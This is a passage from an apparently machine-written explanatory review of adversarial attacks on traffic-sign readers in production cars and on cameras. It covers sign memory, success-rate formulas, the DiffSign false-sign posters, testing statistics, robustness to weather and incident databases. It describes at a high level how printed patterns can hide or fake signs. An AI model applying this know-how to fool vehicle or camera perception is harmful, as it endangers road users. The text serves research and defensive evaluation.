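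The earlier papers generally counted video frames and the later study counted whole drives, so some of the difference between 6.67% and 51.6% may come from how the car uses its detections.

### A sign that stays in memory

In the memory experiment, three of the four vehicle models stored a sign that had been visible for as little as one second. They retained it during waits of up to a minute, until they had passed its location.

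The car kept the sign during a minute's wait, whereas a tracker like the one in the PASS simulations would have lost it after two seconds. A longer timer would have removed the sign when it ran out, wherever the car was. But the sign disappeared when the car passed the spot, so the car must have stored the sign's location as well as its type. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

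The experiment used unaltered signs and stationary cars, so it shows that one second of clear view can be enough for a car to memorise a sign, but not how long a moving car needs. That time determines how many chances a moving car has to memorise a sign as it approaches.

### From frame rates to whole drives

To account for this memory, the researchers propose two measures of system-level success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Suppose a car approaches a sign from distance d at speed v, and needs at least time t to memorise it. The car travels v × t in that time, so the approach has

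m = d / (v × t)

segments, each of which gives the car one chance to memorise the sign.

Let h_i be the probability that a hiding attack keeps the car from memorising the sign in segment i. Since the car never forgets the sign before passing it, the attack has to succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, the probability of this is the product

SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × h_m

For an appearing attack, let a_i be the probability that the car memorises the false sign in segment i. The attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_m). Therefore

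SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_m)

With five segments and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of drives, and an appearing attack in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. A study that reported only the average success rate would give 50% for both attacks.

SysHA also changes which improvements to an attack are worthwhile. Suppose a hiding attack succeeds 50% of the time in four segments and 5% in the fifth. Its average is 41% and its SysHA is 0.3%. Raising the first four segments to 80% adds 24 points to the average but brings SysHA to only 2.0%. Raising only the fifth segment to 50% adds just 9 points to the average but brings SysHA to 3.1%. Wang, Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in published work, where a design could add more than 20 points to the usual success rate but only about one point at the system level.

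Whether a hiding attack succeeds also depends on the car's speed. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign visible from 45 metres away, it has about 20 chances at 5 miles per hour and about four at 25. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of these one-second segments would then succeed in 12% of drives at the lower speed and 66% at the higher one, because it has to work in every segment. By the researchers' formula, their slow drives made hiding a sign especially difficult, and the same attacks might do better at normal speeds.

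They recalculated the results of the three attacks in the white-box setting.

| Attack | Usual success rate | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Multiplying success rates across segments can alone produce reductions of this size. If each attack had the same success rate in every segment, four to six segments would give roughly these results. SIB would still succeed in nearly half of all drives, so memory does not stop a hiding attack that works almost everywhere along the approach.

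### Does memory explain the failures?

Attacks on production cars also have to transfer from the surrogate model to an unfamiliar one. Wang, Xie and colleagues calculate a system-level success rate of about 13% for transferred hiding attacks, which would be about four of 30 combinations, reasonably close to the two that succeeded. On its own, this suggests that memory and imperfect transfer together could explain the result.

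If every drive had an independent 13% chance of success, about ten of the 30 combinations of pattern and car would succeed at least once in three drives, and any given combination would succeed in all three only about once in 450 times. Instead, two combinations succeeded in all three drives and the other 28 never succeeded. Success therefore seems to depend mostly on whether a particular pattern fools a particular car's detector, and much less on chance variation between drives.

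Spatial memory may have blocked some attacks, but it cannot be the only cause of the low success rate. The one car without it resisted every attack, so something else must have protected that car. The car that two of the attacks fooled must therefore have been one of the three with memory. Its memory may not have covered the sign under attack, though, because only one of the two cars that read stop signs kept those signs in memory.

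Poor transfer is a strong candidate for explaining the rest. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SIB's appearing attack digitally on eight detectors without memory. It succeeded in 98.6% of images on YOLOv3, the model used to build it, but averaged about 5% on the other seven. This evidence is indirect because the production cars faced hiding attacks, which Jia, Lu and colleagues found to transfer better. Still, it shows that an attack can fail almost completely on a model it wasn't built on, even when that model has no memory.

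Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by covering an altered sign until the car is close, so that the car has only one or two chances to memorise it. Memory would probably be the reason for the earlier failures if the attacks began to work, but not if they still failed. The testers would also need to uncover a clean sign at the same distance to check that the car can recognise one in the time available.

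### Segments that succeed or fail together

Both formulas assume that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. That is unlikely on a real approach, because neighbouring segments have nearly the same light, viewing angle and background. Suppose a patch always works under cloud and never in sunshine, and half of all drives are cloudy. Its success rate is then 50% in each of five segments. The formulas give a success rate of 3.1% for a hiding attack and 96.9% for an appearing attack, but both would actually succeed in 50% of drives.

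Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If segments tend to succeed or fail together, SysHA underestimates the success rate of hiding attacks and SysAA overestimates that of appearing attacks. In the five-segment case, the true rate would be between 3.1% and 50% for hiding and between 50% and 96.9% for appearing. An appearing attack would still do at least as well as a hiding attack with the same segment rates, so the researchers' general conclusion holds, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

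The problem is worse at low speed. A car at 5 miles per hour covers only about 2.2 metres per second, so consecutive one-second segments look almost the same. Treating 20 of them as independent exaggerates how hard it is to hide the sign. The earlier estimate that a hiding attack would succeed in 12% of slow drives is therefore probably too low.

Published success rates also do not directly give the probabilities used in the formulas. A rate of 50% usually means that the attack worked in half of the frames, while h_i is the probability that the car fails to memorise the sign during a whole segment. If the car memorises a sign after one correct frame, an attack that hides the sign in half of the frames will almost always fail within the segment. If the car needs an unbroken second of detections, the same attack will almost always succeed. Outsiders do not know which rule the car uses, so setting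 h_i to 50% is a guess between these two cases.

SysHA and SysAA are therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how often a car will fail. A tester with access to a car can avoid these assumptions by repeating the whole drive and counting how often the wrong sign appears.

### False signs on two production cars

In a UC Irvine statement (2025), Ningfei Wang, who led the four-car study, said that memory makes spoofing a false stop sign "much easier than we expected". The car tests had focused on hiding attacks, so the evidence for this claim came mainly from the memory experiment and the formulas. Ma and colleagues later provided more direct evidence by testing an appearing attack on two production cars.

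The DiffSign attack uses a text-to-image model to draw a picture that a detector recognises as a traffic sign but most people do not. For example, it can replace the word on a stop sign with a painted ghost. DiffSign adjusts the picture until YOLOv5 detects the intended sign. A second model scores how well the picture matches the written description, which makes DiffSign less likely to draw the real sign. The researchers printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square.

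They first filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across different angles and light conditions, YOLOv5 detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames by day and night, while the false stop sign worked in 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

For the production cars, the researchers used a false 5-kilometre-per-hour limit and, on one car, a false "children crossing" sign. They placed the posters directly ahead or to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched for the false sign on the car's displays. After each drive, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was empty, so that one success could not count again in the next drive.

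The false sign appeared in 97% of drives, while hiding attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time. Spatial memory would produce a difference in this direction, but the two studies used different attacks and signs, and neither identifies its cars, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to memory. DiffSign also transferred better between detectors than SIB, averaging 82.7% across the eight detectors in the digital comparison, compared with 17.0% for SIB. It might therefore have fooled the two cars even if they had no memory.

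Ma and colleagues suggest that memory would raise the stop sign's night-time rate from 47.8% to 100% on a production car. They inferred this from the earlier study, because they tested their two cars only in sunshine. The inference also applies only to cars that can read stop signs, and at least one of the two could not.

The car tests have no reported control with ordinary posters. Many of the generated pictures keep the shape and colours of a real sign, and a car might respond to any round red-and-white logo of the right size. The digital tests partly address this concern. When the researchers removed the part of the search that makes YOLOv5 detect a sign, success fell below 1% for both the stop sign and the speed limit, so the optimisation matters for that detector. Driving the same cars past similar posters made without the optimisation would show whether it also matters for the cars.

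The posters are also more conspicuous than the paper's word "stealthy" suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, though this was much higher than the 12% for SIB.

A false sign on the dashboard counts as a system-level success, but the car may not act on it, so the researchers also ran tests in the PASS simulator. A DiffSign poster made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while SIB's appearing attack never did. They explain that the detector recognised SIB's poster only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA would not capture this difference, because it gives a false detection in the last segment the same value as one in the first.

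The second paper was not an independent replication of the four-car study. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both papers, and the second used a different attack with a different goal. A replication would test the same altered stop signs on the same car models, preferably with a different research team.

### Anonymous cars and public claims

Other teams cannot easily attempt that replication because the researchers have kept the cars anonymous. Wang, Xie and colleagues listed five models, only four of which they had tested, and did not say which results came from which car. Ma and colleagues covered anything in their photographs that could identify the brand.

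There is a good reason for this, since two of the attacks worked every time and anyone with a colour printer could copy them. But it also prevents owners from finding out whether their car is affected, and other researchers from checking whether a later software update has fixed the problem. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the companies of their findings but do not report any response in their conference slides.

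UC Irvine's press release presents the four-car study as a demonstration that cheap stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause dangerous behaviour. It does not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations failed. It cites Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's Autopilot to explain why the research matters, but the tests on production cars measured only whether a sign appeared on the driver's display.

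## How well laboratory results predict behaviour in the field

An altered stop sign makes a car miss a stop on a public road only if four things happen. The attacker has to get the alteration onto the sign, the camera has to preserve it, the model has to make an error, and the car has to act on that error. The probability of the whole sequence is

P(field failure) = P(placed) × P(preserved | placed) × P(model errs | preserved) × P(car acts | model errs)

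where the bar means "given that" and each condition also includes all the earlier ones. The formula is exact and does not assume that the steps are independent. But each rate has to come from cases that have already passed the earlier steps, and laboratory studies rarely measure rates this way.

Digital tests in effect assume that the attacker can always get the adversarial input into the system. RAND, a US research organisation, wants the Department of Defense to judge attacks by their operational feasibility, and considers it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) treats evasion as a middle stage of a longer attack and argues that some common assumptions about the attacker's access are unreasonable. If an attacker did have that access, the system would have a more serious security problem than adversarial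 examples. For example, someone who can change pixels inside a car's computer may also be able to interfere with the brakes.

### Why separate success rates do not multiply

Suppose an attacker successfully puts up an altered sign in 80% of attempts, and half of the cars pass it in dull light and half in sunshine. Each of the attack's three remaining steps succeeds 90% of the time in dull light and 10% of the time in sunshine. Three laboratories each study one of these steps under an even mix of the two conditions, and all correctly report a 50% success rate. Multiplying the rates gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

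The true rate is almost three times as high. All three steps succeed in 72.9% of dull drives (0.9³) and 0.1% of sunny ones (0.1³). The average is 36.5%, and 80% of that is 29.2%. The multiplication gave too low a rate because the images that preserve the alteration come mostly from dull drives, where the model is also likely to err. The laboratory that studied the model used equal numbers of dull and sunny images.

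The error can also go the other way. A car that slows down in dull light has more time to find the sign, so it might act on only 10% of the model's errors in dull light and 90% in sunshine. The laboratories would still report 50% for each step, but the true field rate would be 3.6%.

Published rates are usually hard to combine because they come from different attacks, models and definitions of what counts as an attempt. A success rate from photographs of one printed patch is a poor predictor of whether the simulated car in PASS would run a stop sign, because that car was tested with different patterns. A tester also can't multiply a rate per frame by a rate per drive.

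Driving a complete car past a real altered sign, as in the four-car study, measures the last three steps together and avoids the problem. The chain can still give an upper limit on an attack's success rate. If a car acts on only 5% of the errors that an attack causes on the road, the attack cannot succeed in more than 5% of attempts, however often it causes errors. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people will try the attack, which no test of the car can measure.

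### How much a few runs can show

Complete drives are expensive, so testers often make only a few, which leaves an attack's true success rate uncertain. If an attack succeeds in all of three independent runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from 29% to 100%. The lower limit is the true success rate p at which three successes in three runs would have a probability of 2.5% (p³ = 0.025). Three successes are therefore compatible with an attack that usually fails. By the same rule, no successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 71%.

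| Runs | Lowest true rate if every run succeeds | Highest true rate if no run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| 368 | 99% | 1% |

Comparing two conditions takes more runs. In the doorbell example, no alert arrived on 4 of 100 visits in ordinary clothes, 30 of 100 in a printed coat and 35 of 100 behind an umbrella. The missed-alert rate was 26 percentage points higher with the coat than in ordinary clothes, with an approximate 95% interval of 16 to 36, so 100 visits each are plenty to show a difference. The rate was 5 points higher with the umbrella than with the coat, but the interval runs from −8 to 18, so either could be better at preventing alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the tester would need about 1,400 visits with each.

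These calculations require independent attempts, which consecutive video frames are not. A common correction for N frames in drives of m frames each is

effective number of frames = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive. Ten drives of 200 frames provide 2,000 frames, but if ρ is 0.5 they are worth only about 20 independent ones. A study that calculated its margin of error from all 2,000 would make it about ten times too small.

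Repeated drives past one sign are similarly limited. They share a road and a background, and often take place on the same afternoon, so they can establish only how reliably the attack works at that site. The sample size for a claim about ordinary roads is the number of sites tested, and for a claim about cars in general it is the number of car models. Even if the tester picks one model at random and the attack succeeds in all 100 drives, it might work on as few as 2.5% of models.

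### What to compare the attack with

A car might miss a sign with an adversarial patch in 45 of 100 drives and the unaltered sign in 10. The difference of 35 includes the effect of covering part of the sign. If the car misses the sign in 25 of 100 drives with random patches of the same size in the same place, covering the sign accounts for 15 of the extra misses and the computed pattern for the other 20. The tester should use several random patches, since a single one might be unusually harmful. The tester should also alternate between the conditions so that a passing cloud does not affect only one of them.

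Comparing an attack on a road sign with a natural obstruction, such as a branch in front of the sign, helps to show whether the attack is worse than what a car already encounters. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign partly hidden by a tree in extreme weather. The perception system failed to provide reliable input within the necessary safety margins, even without an adversarial pattern. The same experiments included a deliberately altered stop sign, which also exposed a severe weakness. For the tree to serve as a control, the two simulations would need the same weather, speed and approach, and the tree would have to cover about as much of the sign as the alteration.

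### Noise, fog and new photographs

If adversarial robustness predicted how well a model copes with weather, wear and unfamiliar places, a manufacturer could use one test for all of them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes a strong case for a connection, at least with random noise. It compares worst-case accuracy with corruption robustness, the probability that a model correctly classifies a randomly corrupted image.

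For a linear model, the error rate in noise determines the distance from a clean image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the model's error rate on images with that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If a model errs on 1% of noisy images with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy image of CIFAR-10 size is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks approximately followed this relationship. Testers should therefore expect a model with even a small error rate in noise to have adversarial examples nearby.

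They then tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved the overall result and helped particularly with blur, but it made the model worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe reduction in contrast, the model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. A manufacturer that chose a model based only on its resistance to attacks could therefore end up with a camera that works less well in fog.

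*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) attributes the difference to the structure of the image changes. Adversarial perturbations resemble meaningless noise in many pixels, while fog and blur form patterns across the whole image. This can be only part of the explanation, because adversarial training improved performance on blurred images but reduced it on foggy ones.

Ford and colleagues also found that ordinary image compression could affect accuracy more than the corruption being tested. One ImageNet model was 57% accurate on severely noisy images when software added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the published, compressed versions, although people can hardly see the difference. A model may therefore perform very differently in a device that compresses images before classifying them than it did in the laboratory.

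These corruptions were all synthetic. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven sets of unmodified photographs or video frames that differed from the original test images. More accurate models generally do better on new photographs too, so the researchers corrected for ordinary accuracy:

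effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the original test

Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on the original test usually score 64% on the new images. A defended model that scores 76% on the original test and 66% on the new images then has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

Robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that reproduces the original test set. Robustness to synthetic corruptions was also only weakly correlated with it (0.24). Particular corruptions may be better predictors than the average, but none predicted performance consistently across the natural changes.

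Results for adversarial training were more favourable on video. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among about 20 similar neighbours, a test closer to what a moving camera records than one using separate photographs. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected from their ordinary accuracy. However, for one standard network design, adversarial training lowered worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. The models were less sensitive to small changes between frames, but they recognised fewer objects to begin with.

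The strongest exception was a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, on which one adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Only training on much more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change, but its gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, the best such model cut the accuracy loss from 8.6 points to 7.5.

### Newer tests on signs and sensors

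More recent work has moved from small pixel changes to models of the weather itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the altered image x + δ with G(x, δ), where G is a learned model that can, for example, add snow to a street scene and δ controls how it does so. Training can then search for the snow that causes the largest error:

maximise L(G(x, δ), y) over δ

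*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with standard adversarial training on CURE-TSR, a traffic-sign dataset, using snow and rain of increasing severity. Methods that used a learned weather model consistently did better than ordinary training, standard adversarial training and AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images. Searching for the worst weather gave the best results, but sampling the weather at random took less computation and was not significantly worse.

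This test is more relevant to a sign reader than tests on general photographs, and it supports training for weather directly instead of relying on small-change attacks. But it still uses image files, and G can only prepare a model for the kinds of weather G has learned to produce. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) concludes that researchers still know too little about how modern driving detectors perform in bad weather.

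*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) uses data from real geophysical sensors to distinguish two parts of ordinary reliability, a detector's ability to cope with failed sensors and its ability to find weak signals. It also notes that accuracy on clean data poorly predicts accuracy on corrupted data. Taori and colleagues found that ordinary models' clean accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. These findings are compatible because ImageNetV2 is a new collection of similar photographs, while a corruption such as heavy fog changes the image much more.

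No single score can therefore replace tests in different weather and at new locations. Wear also needs a separate test, with faded signs, scratched lenses and old microphones, because none of these comparisons included ageing equipment.

### Attacks on devices in use

Incident databases might show whether laboratory attacks have reached real devices, but they mix several kinds of evidence. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and an issue as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or has not been detected. It records public allegations without ruling on each one. As of March 2026, it contained 1,366 incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

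Some entries in the AI Incident Database are about research. *Incident 159* concerns a 2019 test of Tesla's lane recognition by Tencent researchers, and the editors have since downgraded it to an issue. The database also holds press coverage of laser tests on LiDAR and of altered street signs, including IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). A count of search results for "adversarial" would therefore include demonstrations in which nobody tried to cause harm.

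MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems (unrelated to the LiDAR benchmark of the same name), distinguishes three levels of evidence for a technique (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from a project that expanded the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents, so the catalogue's growth is not necessarily evidence of more attacks on sensors.

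Two ATLAS cases involving face recognition show why the distinction matters. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which MITRE's own red team used physical means to make a commercial service misidentify a face. The other case was a crime in which two people in China got past the face check of a local government tax system and used a shell company to issue false invoices. MITRE classes this case as an adversarial attack and puts the losses at more than $77 million.

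The criminals hijacked the camera feed, so they did not need a small perturbation or a printed pattern, but AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case under "adversarial example". The case is good evidence that criminals will attack a deployed sensing system when they can gain enough money, but not that they use the methods in most laboratory studies. A more robust face classifier might not have helped, because the false feed could have contained a recognisable face.

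Simpler methods also work in the field. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes local government staff in Wenzhou who wore printed masks of colleagues' faces to clock in for them. The method required no knowledge of the facial recognition model.

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock Safety. By his account, the camera did not detect a vehicle. The result is hard to classify because, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the public physical evidence consists of one test on one camera, without an independent audit or raw logs. One success in one run is compatible with a true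 success rate as low as 2.5%.

The reports also do not mention a pass with the Yaris unwrapped. That control is necessary because these cameras make errors even without an attack. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time, although this figure does not explain the result, since reading a plate is harder than detecting a car. Swearingen also sells clothes with such patterns, so people who are not doing research may soon wear them in front of deployed cameras.

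### Why few reports do not mean low risk

Public reports of computed attacks on deployed sensors and network monitors are rare. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade intrusion detection. The lack of reports is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but its strength depends on how likely an attack would be to appear in a database.

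An attack is reported only if someone notices the failure, recognises it as an attack and makes it public. Suppose printed coats defeat doorbell cameras 1,000 times in a year. If owners notice 20% of the failures, suspect an attack in 10% of those and publicise 25% of the suspected attacks, there will be five reports. A successful hiding attack is especially likely to go unnoticed because the device produces no alert. An owner who finds a parcel missing may blame the courier.

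The databases also have gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that the databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors inconsistently fill in optional fields, including the attacker's intent. This makes it difficult to separate malicious use from accidents and demonstrations.

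Researchers who find a weakness may also have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The sample covers suppliers of AI models, applications and training infrastructure, so it is only indirect evidence about manufacturers of cars and cameras.

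Grosse and colleagues note that evasion attacks have occurred outside research, but that nobody knows how many systems in use are vulnerable to them. Ten reported attacks would be alarming if only 100 vulnerable systems existed, but much less so if there were ten million.

A manufacturer could get better evidence from its own records. It could compare 10,000 logged approaches to stop signs with a reliable map and investigate every sign that the car missed. If none of the missed signs had been altered, the approaches were independent and the investigation missed nothing, the true rate of failures caused by altered signs would be below about 0.04%. But this rate would apply only to the period studied, and it could be low simply because nobody had put up altered signs.
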